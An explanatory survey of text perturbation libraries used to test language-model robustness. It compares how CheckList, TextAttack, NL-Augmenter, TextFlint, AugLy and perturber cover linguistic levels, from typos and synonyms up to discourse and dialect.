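# Which linguistic phenomena text perturbation libraries cover and which they neglect

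## What text perturbation libraries are and how language divides into levels

Text perturbation libraries are collections of code that make small, controlled edits, called perturbations, to written text. Researchers apply them to the questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers) and compare a language model's score before and after. If a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong after two letters are swapped, the first answer is weaker evidence of its ability. The code or prompt that produces one kind of edit, such as a keyboard typo or a change from "do not" to "don't", is a transformation, and the full list of transformations in a library is its inventory. A library can expose only weaknesses to the kinds of edit in its inventory, so a good score after a dozen kinds of typo doesn't show how the model would handle a reordered argument, a hint or another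 dialect.

### Why testers edit benchmark questions

Researchers usually test a language model on data it did not see in training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the CheckList library, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) objected that such data often contain the same biases as the training data, so the score can overstate the model's ability. Benchmark questions also tend to be tidy, while real users make typos and phrase the same question in several ways. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built the evaluation in *Brittlebench* around this difference.

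Editing an old question takes little work because the original answer usually still applies. Adding a typo, for example, doesn't require anyone to write a new question or check its answer. The tester can even do without known answers. If a tweet tells an airline that its writer wants to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change whether a model classifies the tweet as friendly or hostile. The tester can check this without deciding which label is correct.

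Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test. They pair it with a directional test, where the tester knows which way the answer should or should not move. If someone adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the model should not rate it as more positive. If two questions ask for the population of England and one is changed to ask about Turkey, the model should stop calling them duplicates. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind Stanford's HELM framework, makes a similar distinction between invariance and equivariance. The paper reports that equivariance is much harder to automate, because every edit that changes the meaning needs a new correct answer, so it uses rewritten examples from the creators of existing datasets.

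### What a library adds

A typo generator is easy to write, and research groups used to write their own. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) described a field in which each attack on a language model had its own code repository, and reimplementing another group's attack was slow and error-prone because publications left out small details. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) makes a similar complaint that two studies may both test "typos" but make different edits, so their results can't safely be compared.

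A library gives each edit a name and one definition. In perturber, for example, a tester supplies the text, the name of the perturbation, its settings and a seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as which letters to swap, so the same seed gives every tester the same typos in the same places. This works for rule-based transformations, which run on fixed code and word lists. Model-backed transformations use a language model to rewrite the text, and the wording can differ between runs, so Tran does not promise that they are reproducible.

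Some libraries record more than a name for each transformation. In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues had every contributor declare in the code which languages and tasks a transformation suits, along with keywords such as "lexical" or "possible-meaning-alteration". Some libraries also reuse code from other projects. TextAttack's *Augmenter Recipes API* lists a recipe that reuses CheckList's changes to names, places, numbers and contractions, and perturber can run ten of Brittlebench's edits through the original engine.

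Libraries differ in whether they combine edits. The HELM framework applies a single perturbation to each test item, according to its *Code Structure*. With perturber, the tester can apply one edit to the output of another, and the order then matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", but deleting the space first gives "Helloworld".

Besides transformations, many toolkits contain filters and adversarial attacks. A filter selects test items that have some property, without changing their text, so that the tester can score them separately. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) calls the selected items a subpopulation and gives the example of film reviews shorter than fifty words.

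An adversarial attack is a search for an edit that makes a particular model fail. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, define it for text classification. Let *x* be a text with the correct label *y*, and let *F* be a model that classifies it correctly, so that *F*(*x*) = *y*. The attack turns *x* into a slightly different text *x̂* whose correct label is still *y*, but for which *F*(*x̂*) ≠ *y*. Morris and colleagues break the procedure into four parts:

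- a goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded
- constraints, which reject edits that stray too far from the original
- a transformation, which proposes candidate edits
- a search method, which tries candidates on the model and keeps the promising ones

In their example, a model classifies "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive. When the attack replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", the model classifies the phrase as negative with full confidence.

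The difference between transformations and attacks matters when comparing models. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *TextFlint* that a transformation generates text without using the model under test, whereas their attacks need its prediction scores. Two models tested with the same transformation and seed therefore receive identical inputs, while an attack usually produces different inputs for each model, fitted to its weaknesses. However, Zeng and colleagues also count "blind" attacks, which work like transformations because they use no information about the model.

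### Same meaning and same answer

Invariance tests and attacks both assume that an edit preserves either the text's meaning or its label, two properties the literature often conflates. An edit is meaning-preserving if human readers would still understand the text the same way, and label-preserving if the correct answer to the task stays the same.

Consider this sentence:

*Anna sold the old car to Ben in Paris because she needed money.*

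Replacing "old" with its antonym "new" changes what the sentence claims about the car. It doesn't change the labels in part-of-speech tagging, where a model marks each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, because both words are adjectives. Gui and colleagues include an antonym swap for this sort of task. They go further with a transformation that turns "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk", which is close to nonsense but still gives a tagger a fair test.

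Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task, and sometimes on the individual question. If "new" replaces "old", the answer to "Who bought the car?" is still Ben, but the answer to "Was the car old?" changes from yes to no. Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the label. For example, changing "do not" to "don't" may change the correct answer if the task is to judge how formal a text is.

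Authors use the terms for these properties differently. Romanou and colleagues call an edit "semantics-preserving" when it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing the reader needs to reach it, which is label preservation with a safeguard. Tran uses the same term but tests it by asking a language model whether the two texts mean the same. An opening line that adds a persona or a burst of emotion to a question meets the first standard, because the answer has not changed, but often fails the second, because the message has new content. Dhole and colleagues use a looser notion, the "quasi-paraphrase", and label each transformation in their library by hand as always preserving meaning, possibly changing it, or adding to it.

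A label in a catalogue does not guarantee that a given output will match it. TextAttack's documentation shows a word-swapping tool applied to "What I cannot create, I do not understand." One output ends in "I do not fathom", which is fine, but another begins "What I notable create", which is ungrammatical.

### One sentence, edited level by level

Linguists divide language into levels, and an edit can change any one of them. The table below shows an edit to the sentence about Anna at each level, followed by two edits that involve more than one level. In every version, the answer to "Who bought the car?" is Ben.

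| Level | What the edit changes | The sentence after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Letters, spacing, layout | Anna sold the old car to Ben in Paris becuase she needed money. |
| Words | One word for another | Anna sold the old automobile to Ben in Paris because she needed money. |
| Word forms | Endings for tense, number or person | Anna sells the old car to Ben in Paris because she needs money. |
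| Sentence structure | The grammatical arrangement | Anna sold Ben the old car in Paris because she needed money. |
| Sentence meaning | How the sentence expresses who did what, how many, or whether it happened | Ben bought the old car from Anna in Paris because she needed money. |
| Discourse | Links between clauses and sentences | Anna needed money. So she sold the old car to Ben in Paris. |
| Use in context | What the reader has to infer | Anna sold the old car to Ben in Paris. Her rent was overdue. |
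| World knowledge (cuts across levels) | Wording whose equivalence depends on an outside fact | Anna sold the old car to Ben in the French capital because she needed money. |
| Language variety (cuts across levels) | Dialect, regional standard or degree of formality | Anna done sold the old car to Ben in Paris because she needed money. |

The misspelling "becuase" hardly slows a human reader, but it can matter more to a language model. The model receives text as tokens (chunks from a fixed vocabulary, often whole words) rather than letters, so one typo may split a common word into several rare tokens.

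Some of these edits preserve meaning better than others. The third version moves the sale into the present, so it would fail a strict test of meaning, though it would still pass the question about Ben. Buying and selling describe the same transaction, but after the swap "because she needed money" explains Ben's purchase instead of Anna's sale, so he sounds as if he were doing her a favour. Small changes in meaning like this are common when an edit changes more than single words, and finding them takes a reader who follows the whole sentence.

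The version with the overdue rent doesn't state the reason for the sale. Readers infer it because they expect a writer to mention unpaid rent for some purpose. Linguists call the study of such effects pragmatics. Gui and colleagues illustrate it with "It's cold in here", which in some settings is a request to close the windows.

World knowledge is not a level of language in the same sense. In the French capital example, the edit swaps one phrase for another, and only someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can see that the meaning is the same. The last row depends instead on knowledge of dialect. In African American English and many Southern varieties of American English, "done" before a verb marks an action as complete. This is a rule of grammar in those varieties, so a tester who treats it as an error has misunderstood the sentence.

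Another type of edit, the long-context edit, spans more than one sentence. A report might mention on page one that Anna needed money and on page forty that she sold the car. Moving the first remark to page thirty would test whether a model can still connect the two.

The level of an edit is easy to confuse with its size. Replacing "because" with "although" in the original sentence changes one word, as the "automobile" edit does, but it is a discourse edit because it alters how the two halves of the sentence relate. Many libraries sort edits by size. Zeng and colleagues distinguish character-level, word-level and sentence-level attacks, and the last group includes both paraphrases and added distracting sentences. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) labels character edits "syntactic" and word edits "semantic", which is not how linguists use those terms. Romanou and colleagues group their edits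 mostly by the part of the prompt they change. NL-Augmenter comes closer to the linguists' layers, with tags that run from "character" and "morphological" (word forms) to "discourse", though it has none for pragmatics. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) organises its test framework by linguistic level, from spelling to dialect and style.

### The libraries in order of appearance

Several of these tools were first built for data augmentation, which means generating synthetic training data from existing text. One is Edward Ma's nlpaug (2019). *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (2021) describes the aim as more varied training examples without collecting new ones. Some changes in wording that would spoil a test can be useful in training data, which helps explain why nlpaug can replace words with antonyms as well as synonyms.

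Three libraries followed in 2020. CheckList borrows from software engineering the practice of testing what a program does without looking inside it. It gives users a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events, along with templates and ready-made edits for writing the tests. TextAttack gathered published attacks into one framework so that researchers could compare them fairly and train more robust models on the altered texts. OpenAttack, from a group centred on Tsinghua University, was designed to complement TextAttack with sentence-level attacks and support for Chinese.

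The next year, new projects tried to unify the field. Robustness Gym put filters, transformations, attacks and ready-made test sets behind a single interface. TextFlint, from Fudan University, added task-specific edits in English and Chinese and drew on linguistics for ideas. NL-Augmenter grew out of an open workshop where participants submitted working code instead of papers, and at least two reviewers examined each contribution. It ended up with the largest inventory of its time.

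Meta's AugLy helped produce the dataset for a competition on detecting copied images in 2021, and the paper describing it appeared in January 2022. AugLy imitates the changes people make to social media posts, sometimes to evade automatic moderation, and it covers images, audio and video as well as text. HELM appeared in November 2022, with perturbations as one part of a much broader evaluation of language models. To test fairness, its code also swaps gendered terms and, according to its current documentation, Chinese personal names.

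Two projects from 2026 address the large models now in use. Brittlebench, also from Meta, runs edited versions of popular benchmarks and estimates how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from the difficulty of the questions and how much from their wording. IBM's perturber supplies only the edits, and other people's programs test the models and score the results.

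## Counting a library's edits by linguistic level

NL-Augmenter has 117 transformations and CheckList has 12, but NL-Augmenter doesn't necessarily test ten times as much of language. A library with only forty kinds of typo would test far less than one with a single edit at each of nine linguistic levels, even though it would have more edits.

A library's coverage is the range of edits it can make at each linguistic level. A tester can only estimate it by counting the library's entries at each level and judging whether there are many, a few or none. The tester can't calculate the share of possible edits covered, because linguists have no complete list of the ways to rearrange a sentence or hint at a request. Even the rough estimate depends on what the library treats as one entry, whether entries overlap and which level each edit belongs to.

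### Published sizes

In the NL-Augmenter paper, Dhole and colleagues compared seven libraries. Their figures date from around 2021, when the workshop behind NL-Augmenter collected its contributions.

| Library | Transformations |
|---|---|
| CheckList | 12 |
| OpenAttack | 15 |
| nlpaug | 16 |
| TextAttack | 19 |
| Robustness Gym | fewer than 20 |
| TextFlint | 80 |
| NL-Augmenter | 117 |

Some of these figures have held up. OpenAttack's *Attackers API* still has 15 entries, and nlpaug still offers 16 ways of altering text, though the latest release listed on its page is from July 2022. TextAttack has grown. Its documentation now lists 20 concrete word swaps and, in other parts, four swaps for Chinese, two ways to insert words, one to delete them, one to shuffle them and two to rewrite a whole sentence, for a total of 30, not counting a separate package for merging words. TextFlint's current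 transformations are grouped by task, with no total.

The 2021 comparison does not include AugLy. One build of AugLy's documentation lists 15 text edits, not counting a slot for the user's own function and a baseline that only splits the text into tokens and rejoins them. The newest library, perturber, has 68 entries.

Dhole and colleagues qualify their transformation counts for TextAttack and NL-Augmenter because the transformations in both libraries are configurable and each can contain several "child" transformations. NL-Augmenter's organisers received 170 submissions and accepted 117 transformations and 23 filters, so 117 is the number of transformations that passed review rather than the number of distinct edits the library can make.

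NL-Augmenter's reviewers rejected duplicates, but many similar entries remain. Six have names that mention abbreviations or acronyms, for categories such as countries and states, weekdays and months, and French and English. Three others are versions of "Butter Fingers", which imitates clumsy typing. One is general, one is for Indian languages, and one is for Chinese typed in pinyin (the Latin-letter spelling of Chinese). Each is useful to someone testing that language or task, but the three typing entries count only once in a measure of how many parts of language the library covers.

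### Why entries are poor units

Typos show how much a count depends on what is treated as one entry. TextAttack has separate transformations for swapping neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one and hitting the wrong key. In nlpaug, one entry inserts, replaces, swaps or deletes letters, another imitates keyboard slips and a third uses a dictionary of misspellings. AugLy puts all of these into a single function with a setting for the type of typo. Counting entries therefore gives five for TextAttack, three for nlpaug and one for AugLy, though their abilities are roughly the same.

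The AugLy and nlpaug counts also overlap, because AugLy uses nlpaug as the backbone of its text edits. Adding the two counts to get 31 would count some of the same code twice.

perturber splits and merges its own entries unevenly. It has three entries for padding a text with blank lines, quotation marks or spaces, although the operation is the same each time. Yet a single entry rewrites a text in any of five registers: formal, casual, academic, legal or a child's. The entry for realistic typos covers eight kinds of slip, including missed spaces, although another entry exists just for deleting the space between two words.

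OpenAttack presents a different problem because its entries are attacks, which pair an edit with a search method. Genetic, PSO, PWWS and TextFooler all take a word-replacement component as a setting, according to OpenAttack, and differ mainly in how they choose and test replacements. These four entries therefore count as one linguistic edit, even though their search methods differ.

OpenAttack's SCPN entry rewrites a sentence to fit a grammatical template, and it comes with ten templates. One opens the sentence with a prepositional phrase ("In Paris, Anna sold the car"), and another turns it into a question. Twelve of the 15 attacks change only characters or words, so SCPN provides most of the library's grammatical variety.

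The linguistic level of some entries also depends on the input sentence. TextAttack's contraction transformation uses a fixed list of pairs, most of them ordinary contractions such as "do not" to "don't". The list also turns "isn't" into "ain't", which in many settings marks dialect or informal speech. The same entry therefore makes a spelling-like change in one sentence and a change of language variety in another.

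Libraries can also combine several edits into one entry. In TextAttack, the CheckList recipe combines four kinds of edit, and another recipe combines synonym replacement, synonym insertion, word deletion and word-order swaps. Counting these recipes as well as their parts would inflate the total.

### NL-Augmenter's level tags

Counting entries by linguistic level should give a better picture than a total, and NL-Augmenter tags its entries by level. The tag has eight substantive values: discourse, semantic, style, lexical, syntactic, word-order, morphological and character. Annotators could also choose "other", "multiple", "unclear" or "not applicable". A script collected the keywords contributors had written into their code, and contributors then reviewed and added to them. People assigned some tags by hand.

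Dhole and colleagues give these totals:

| Level tag | Number |
|---|---|
| Lexical | 44 |
| Multiple | 25 |
| Character | 6 |
| Semantic | 3 |
| Syntactic | 3 |
| Morphological | 3 |
| Word-order | 2 |
| Other | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Total as printed | 92 |

Nearly half of the tags are lexical. Syntactic, word-order, morphological and semantic edits together account for 11 tags. Some of the 25 tags marked "multiple" may involve grammar, which could raise that number a little, but the label doesn't record which levels an edit combines.

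The table has no row for discourse or style, and its rows add up to 88 tags instead of 92. It most likely leaves out four tags because it also reports model scores. The rows account for every evaluation in the table's totals, so the missing tags must belong to entries that nobody ran on a model. Some of them may be discourse or style tags.

NL-Augmenter does contain edits at those levels, including "Discourse Marker Substitution", "Sentence Reordering" and "Style Transfer from Informal to Formal". The tag table therefore omits the library's edits to the links between sentences. It has only 92 tags for 117 transformations, so at least 25 transformations have no level tag.

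Dhole and colleagues call the tags "noisy". They found, for instance, that edits tagged as always preserving meaning hurt model performance more than edits tagged as possibly changing it. They suspect that inconsistent annotation may be part of the reason, and they recommend checking how often annotators agree before relying on the tags. Lexical edits would still lead if a good many tags were wrong, but a single wrong tag could erase the difference between three syntactic edits and two word-order edits.

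### Sorting perturber by hand

perturber's catalogue is small enough to sort entry by entry. Even here the total depends on who is counting. Tran gives 68 public entries in 11 families. The paper's reproducibility test, however, divides the perturbations into 63 that run on fixed code and 16 that call a language model, 79 in all. The figure matches the 68 public entries plus ten that reuse Brittlebench's engine and one that Tran withheld for licensing reasons. Each of the ten also has a version of IBM's own among the 68.

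Eight of the 68 are out of scope by Tran's definition, because they hide instructions in the text or otherwise change the task. Of the remaining 60, one returns the text unchanged so that testers have a reference point. That leaves 59 entries that edit something:

| perturber family | Entries | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 15 | typos, synonyms, missing punctuation |
| Character | 11 | capital letters, accents, look-alike symbols |
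| Paraphrasing | 9 | rewording by a language model |
| Formatting | 6 | line breaks, tabs, list markers |
| Schema | 6 | reordering a JSON Schema |
| Normalization | 6 | "e.g." to "for example", straight to curly quotes |
| Padding | 3 | blank lines around the text |
| Reasoning | 2 | restating a question with negations |
| Context | 1 | an emotional opening line |

Of the 59 entries, 47 (about four in five) belong to the schema, word-level, character, formatting, normalization and padding families. These entries act on words, characters, spacing, layout, written conventions or JSON Schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the format a model's answer must follow.

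The families describe where an edit takes place, which isn't always its linguistic level. Eleven of the 15 "word-level" entries change letters, spaces or punctuation, for example by dropping apostrophes, stretching "so" into "sooo" or putting a space inside a word. Similarly, nine of TextAttack's 20 "word swaps" alter characters, some of them with invisible Unicode symbols.

Each of the 59 entries is counted at the linguistic level it changes, according to its description. Free rewrites have their own row because nobody knows beforehand whether a language model will change the vocabulary, the grammar or both. The last column of the table below shows the result if every borderline entry moves to a higher level or, where it applies, to language variety.

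| Level | Entries | What they do | Borderline entries moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, spacing, layout | 36 | typos, case, accents, punctuation, spacing, emoji, padding | 35 |
| Words | 7 | synonyms, confusable words, dropped function words, contractions, abbreviations, dates and units, model-written rewording | 5 |
| Word forms | 0 | | 1 |
| Sentence structure | 1 | grammatical paraphrase | 2 |
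| Sentence meaning | 1 | restatement through negation | 1 |
| Discourse | 1 | reordering of a task's framing | 1 |
| Use in context | 1 | emotional opening line | 1 |
| World knowledge | 0 | | 0 |
| Language variety | 1 | change of register | 4 |
| No fixed level | 5 | free paraphrase, round-trip translation, simplification, wordier phrasing, a persona's voice | 3 |
| Not natural language | 6 | changes to a JSON Schema | 6 |

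Several placements are open to argument. Changing "color" to "colour" alters one letter, but the edit is meant to move from American to British English, so it could count as a change of variety. Simplified wording and a persona's voice could also count as changes of variety, because they change the register. The table counts contractions as word edits because they fuse two words without changing an ending for tense, number or person. Gui and colleagues treat contraction as part of morphology, the study of how words are built, and by their reading perturber would have one word-form edit.

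The main count includes perturber's deletion of words such as "the" and "of" among the word edits, because the library deletes words that appear on a list and builds no new structure. It keeps question words, negations and words that carry logic. The deletion could also count as a change of sentence structure, since the deleted words help to hold a sentence together.

The discourse entry is the weakest. Tran describes it as reordering or inverting how a task is framed, and links it to the order of premises in a reasoning problem. But the worked example is a short question beginning "What is the capital of France", which has no premises to reorder. The edited version begins "Why did the capital of France", yet the language model used to judge the pair labeled the meaning as the same. The entry for an emotional opening line is also doubtful, because it adds a feeling to the message instead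 of expressing the same message differently. A strict count would find no edits in perturber at either level.

These disputes affect only a few entries. Character and word edits make up 43 of the 59 in the main count, and 40 if the borderline cases move. They make up most of the list partly because Tran set out to collect surface changes that a real user could make and that a human would read as unchanged, and most typing and pasting accidents affect characters.

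Every edit in perturber above the word level, including the free rewrites, calls a language model, so its output can vary between runs. The library's reproducible tests are therefore limited to characters, layout, words and schemas.

Counting entries also assumes that each one works as intended. Tran checked this by asking Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, whether 313 pairs of original and edited texts meant the same. The share of pairs judged to have the same meaning was 1.00 for formatting, normalization and padding, and 0.74 for the word-level family. The average was 0.67 for in-scope entries and 0.15 for out-of-scope ones, so the model did distinguish the two groups. However, all the pairs came from six hand-picked inputs, at most two of which were JSON. This sample was enough to find two bugs, but it isn't enough to decide which individual edits should be counted.

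### TextFlint's linguistic tree

Gui and colleagues started from linguistic levels when deciding what TextFlint's tests should vary, and they arranged its edits in a tree. The library has 20 universal transformations and 60 for particular tasks. Gui and colleagues name 44 of these in describing the tree, counting each pair of edits, such as adding and removing punctuation, as one.

- **Morphology** has 12 entries, on prefixes, tense, contractions, acronyms and misspellings.
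- **Paradigmatic relations** has five. Four replace a word with an alternative, such as a synonym, an antonym or a different number, and the other adds or removes a negation.
- **Syntax** has 13 and covers both the exchange of phrases and the addition of optional ones.
- **Pragmatics** has 11, most of which imitate speakers who say too much, too little or something irrelevant.
- **Model-related** edits number three and target known habits of language models, such as relying on where in a passage the answer appears.

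The tree spreads its entries more evenly than NL-Augmenter's tags do, partly because of how it defines its categories. Five of its 12 morphology entries are misspellings, keyboard slips and text-scanning errors. Gui and colleagues include them because a misspelling damages a word's form but not its meaning. Under the rule applied to perturber, these five entries are character edits.

The syntax branch has a similar mismatch. It is based on syntactic categories, which are groups of expressions that can replace one another without making a sentence ungrammatical. Many of its entries therefore swap one name for another, as when "I love NLP" becomes "I love Shanghai". The category guides the choice of replacement, but the edit changes only a word, so the sentence keeps its structure.

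Three of the 13 entries clearly alter the arrangement. One moves an element, turning "Heig, born in Shanghai, was graduated from Fudan University" into "Born in Shanghai, Heig was graduated from Fudan University." Another inserts a relative clause, and the third adds or removes a branch of the sentence's grammatical tree. The same question applies to the pragmatics branch, whose entries add or shuffle sentences, change punctuation and so on.

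These choices affect how people read the results. TextFlint can generate a report on a model's weaknesses in vocabulary, syntax and semantics. If a model makes an error because of an unfamiliar name, and the edit that introduced the name is classified as syntactic, a reader of the report could conclude that the model has trouble with grammar.

### Levels across six libraries

The table below applies the same rule to six libraries, counting entries as each library lists them. "Many" means six or more, "few" means one to five and "none" means zero. "Doubtful" means that the only candidates are entries whose name or description points to the level but whose edit could equally belong to a lower one. Random shuffles of words count as word edits because the result usually has little or no grammatical structure. Free rewrites and added sentences count at no level unless the library describes them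 in terms of one. The table omits OpenAttack because its entries are attacks.

The TextFlint cells are based on the 44 edits in the tree, the NL-Augmenter cells on the entries' tags and names, and the cells for the other four libraries on their catalogues. A cell can therefore understate a library that puts several edits into one entry, as with nlpaug's "few" for characters. The word-form cell for TextAttack is based on one transformation, which swaps a word for another of its forms, such as "schedule" for "scheduling".

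NL-Augmenter's count for language variety is "many" because it has six entries on British and American spelling, slang, formality, style and the two Chinese writing systems. None of the six names refers to the grammar of a dialect. NL-Augmenter's count for world knowledge is "few", and the entries counted include a unit converter. TextFlint's count for world knowledge is doubtful because it depends on an edit that spells out acronyms such as USTC (University of Science and Technology of China).

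| Level | TextAttack | nlpaug | AugLy | TextFlint | NL-Augmenter | perturber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, spacing, layout | many | few | many | many | many | many |
| Words | many | many | few | many | many | many |
| Word forms | few | none | none | few | few | none |
| Sentence structure | none | none | none | few | few | few |
| Sentence meaning | none | none | none | few | few | few |
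| Discourse | none | none | none | few | few | doubtful |
| Use in context | none | none | none | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful |
| World knowledge | none | none | none | doubtful | few | none |
| Language variety | none | none | none | doubtful | many | few |

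## Edits to characters, layout and single words

All six libraries in the comparison can edit characters and single words, and TextAttack, nlpaug and AugLy can do little else. Readers barely notice most of these edits, but the edits can still cause a language model to make errors because they change the tokens it receives.

### What the model receives

A toy tokenizer (a program that cuts text into tokens) shows the effect. Suppose its vocabulary contains "Anna", "did", "not", "sell", "their", "there", "car" and "automobile", the pieces "didn" and "'t", the full stop, the space and every letter. It treats one space before a word as part of that word and spells out unknown words letter by letter. The sentence "Anna did not sell their car." takes seven tokens.

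| Edit | Text after the edit | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anna did not sell their car. | Anna · did · not · sell · their · car · . | 7 |
| Keyboard slip | Anna did not selk their car. | Anna · did · not · s · e · l · k · their · car · . | 10 |
| Scanning error | Anna did not sell thcir car. | Anna · did · not · sell · t · h · c · i · r · car · . | 11 |
| Look-alike letter | the same, with a Cyrillic "а" in "car" | Anna · did · not · sell · their · c · а · r · . | 9 |
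| Capitals | ANNA DID NOT SELL THEIR CAR. | one for each letter, plus the full stop | 23 |
| Doubled space | the same, with two spaces after "did" | Anna · did · (space) · not · sell · their · car · . | 8 |
| Contraction | Anna didn't sell their car. | Anna · didn · 't · sell · their · car · . | 7 |
| Synonym | Anna did not sell their automobile. | Anna · did · not · sell · their · automobile · . | 7 |
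| Wrong word | Anna did not sell there car. | Anna · did · not · sell · there · car · . | 7 |

Real vocabularies are far larger and include many fragments and capitalised words. A real typo therefore usually breaks a word into two or three pieces, and capitals add fewer tokens than they do here. The contrast between the upper and lower rows still holds. In Tran's examples, doubled spaces lengthened one exam question from 7 tokens to 9, while a confusable word left another at 20. The model got both questions wrong after the edit, so extra tokens can't be the only reason models fail. Tran makes no claim about which property of an edit causes the failures.

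Changes in token count also limit which edits researchers can study by looking inside a model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on the clean text into a run on the edited text to see which parts of the model matter. This works only if the two texts line up token by token. Typos, random word replacements and synonyms can break that alignment, so the paper applied patching only to random token swaps and token shuffles, which hardly resemble anything a person would type.

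### Typos, scanning errors and look-alike letters

A basic typo generator picks a random word and changes one letter. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, insert, delete or double a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a letter with one from an adjacent key. To keep words recognisable, their code never deletes the first or last letter. Another of their methods replaces words with misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, such as "florescent" for "fluorescent".

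Fingers slip in more regular ways than a random choice of letters suggests. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator called MulTypo around some of these regularities. It works in four steps:

1. Multiply the number of words by a chosen typo rate and round the result to get the number of typos.
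2. Pick a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because long words attract more typos.
3. Pick a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end.
4. Replace, insert, delete or swap a letter there, using the layout of the keyboard.

At a rate of 10%, the six words about Anna's car get 0.6 typos, which rounds to one. MulTypo picks the word with probability proportional to the square root of its length. These square roots add up to about 11.4, so "their" has a √5/11.4, or 20%, chance of receiving the typo, and "car" has a 15% chance. MulTypo swaps two letters only if different hands type them. On an English keyboard, the hands alternate throughout "their", so it can become "thier", a familiar mistake. The left hand types all of "car", so MulTypo never swaps its letters to make "cra".

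Scanning errors depend on the shapes of letters, not their positions on a keyboard. Software that reads printed pages may confuse "e" with "c" or "rn" with "m", and a generator can imitate this with a table of similar shapes. Such errors suit tests on digitised archives or scanned invoices better than tests on chat messages.

Some character edits can leave the text looking identical on screen. For example, perturber can replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, or put zero-width spaces between letters. Few users would do this by accident, but Tran counts look-alike letters as natural changes because the text reads the same and contains no added instruction.

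That argument doesn't work for every entry. One of perturber's edits adds a Unicode control character that makes text run from right to left. Tran includes it for the same reason, but notes that many viewers display the result reversed. A person would then see "rac" where the model receives "car" and a control character. This makes the text harder for the reader than for the model, the opposite of what a robustness test should do.

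### Capitals, layout and contractions

Changing case keeps the letters the same but can alter meaning or tone. "US" and "us" are different words, and capitals in a chat message may read as shouting. perturber can capitalise a whole text, capitalise the first letter of every word, or flip the case of random letters.

Layout edits change the spaces, line breaks and markers around the words. perturber's list includes breaking lines at a fixed width, as in text pasted from an email, and swapping spaces for tabs. It also includes adding blank lines before and after the text, which shifts the position of every later token. According to Tran, this padding is among the most disruptive edits in the catalogue.

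Layout edits are safe only where the layout carries no meaning. Indentation is part of Python's grammar, so replacing spaces with tabs can break a program. perturber can also wrap a text in code delimiters, which might lead a model to treat an ordinary question as text to quote instead of answer.

Contraction edits swap forms that occur at different rates in training data. The toy tokenizer splits both "did not" and "didn't" into two tokens, so a contraction is closer to a synonym than to a typo.

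### Three sources of synonyms

**WordNet** is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense. A simple transformation replaces a word with another from one of its sets. The word "car" shares a set with "automobile", but it shares others with "railcar" and with "gondola", the cabin under an airship. A program that ignores senses can therefore produce "Anna did not sell their gondola." The perturber library tries to choose the sense from the context. Even a synonym with a related sense can be wrong, as when "precious stone" became "valued rock" in one question from Moradi and Samwald.

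**Word vectors** are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which words occur. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The transformation replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours, which may have a different meaning, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often share contexts. TextAttack's documentation shows eleven outputs for the sentence about creating and understanding, and seven of them are ungrammatical. Five of the seven replace a word with another form of itself, as in "What I cannot creations". The method found words with related meanings without checking whether they fitted the grammar.

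Masked language models are trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it. The transformation hides a word and replaces it with one of the model's predictions. The new sentence is usually fluent because the model uses the context, but its meaning may change. In "Anna did not sell their ___", for example, "house" fits as well as "automobile". TextAttack includes a method of this type called CLARE, which can also insert a new word or merge two words into one. Its outputs need a check that the meaning is preserved, such as the constraints that Morris and colleagues describe.

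### Wrong words, wrong senses and numbers

A typo normally produces a string that isn't a word, so a reader notices it at once. A real-word error puts a valid word in the wrong place, such as "there" for "their". The code to generate these errors needs only a list of confusable pairs, but a reader has to use the grammar of the sentence to correct them, since "their car" makes sense and "there car" doesn't. Real-word errors also differ from typos in tokenization, because the model gets a common token that happens to be the wrong one.

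Such errors can change a model's answer. Tran gives the example of a school science question, "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", where changing "of" to "off" switched the model's answer from wind to snow. Across 1,172 questions, swapping confusable words barely changed any model's average score. Around fifty answers changed for each model, but the correct answers it gained and lost nearly cancelled out.

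Whether swapping two confusable words preserves meaning depends on the pair. Most readers can easily correct "off the following" to "of the following". But if "He walked away from the desert" becomes "He walked away from the dessert", the new sentence is grammatical and plausible, so readers cannot tell from it that a word was changed. Each pair in a list of confusable words therefore needs to be judged separately, sometimes for each sentence.

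When a synonym has the wrong sense, it can be unclear whether the model or the synonym list is at fault. Moradi and Samwald report that a model misclassified the question "What is the diam of a golf game ball?" after WordNet supplied "diam" for "diameter" and "golf game" for "golf". They count this as the model's error, but a person might also hesitate over the question, so the example is as much evidence of a flaw in the synonym list as of one in the model.

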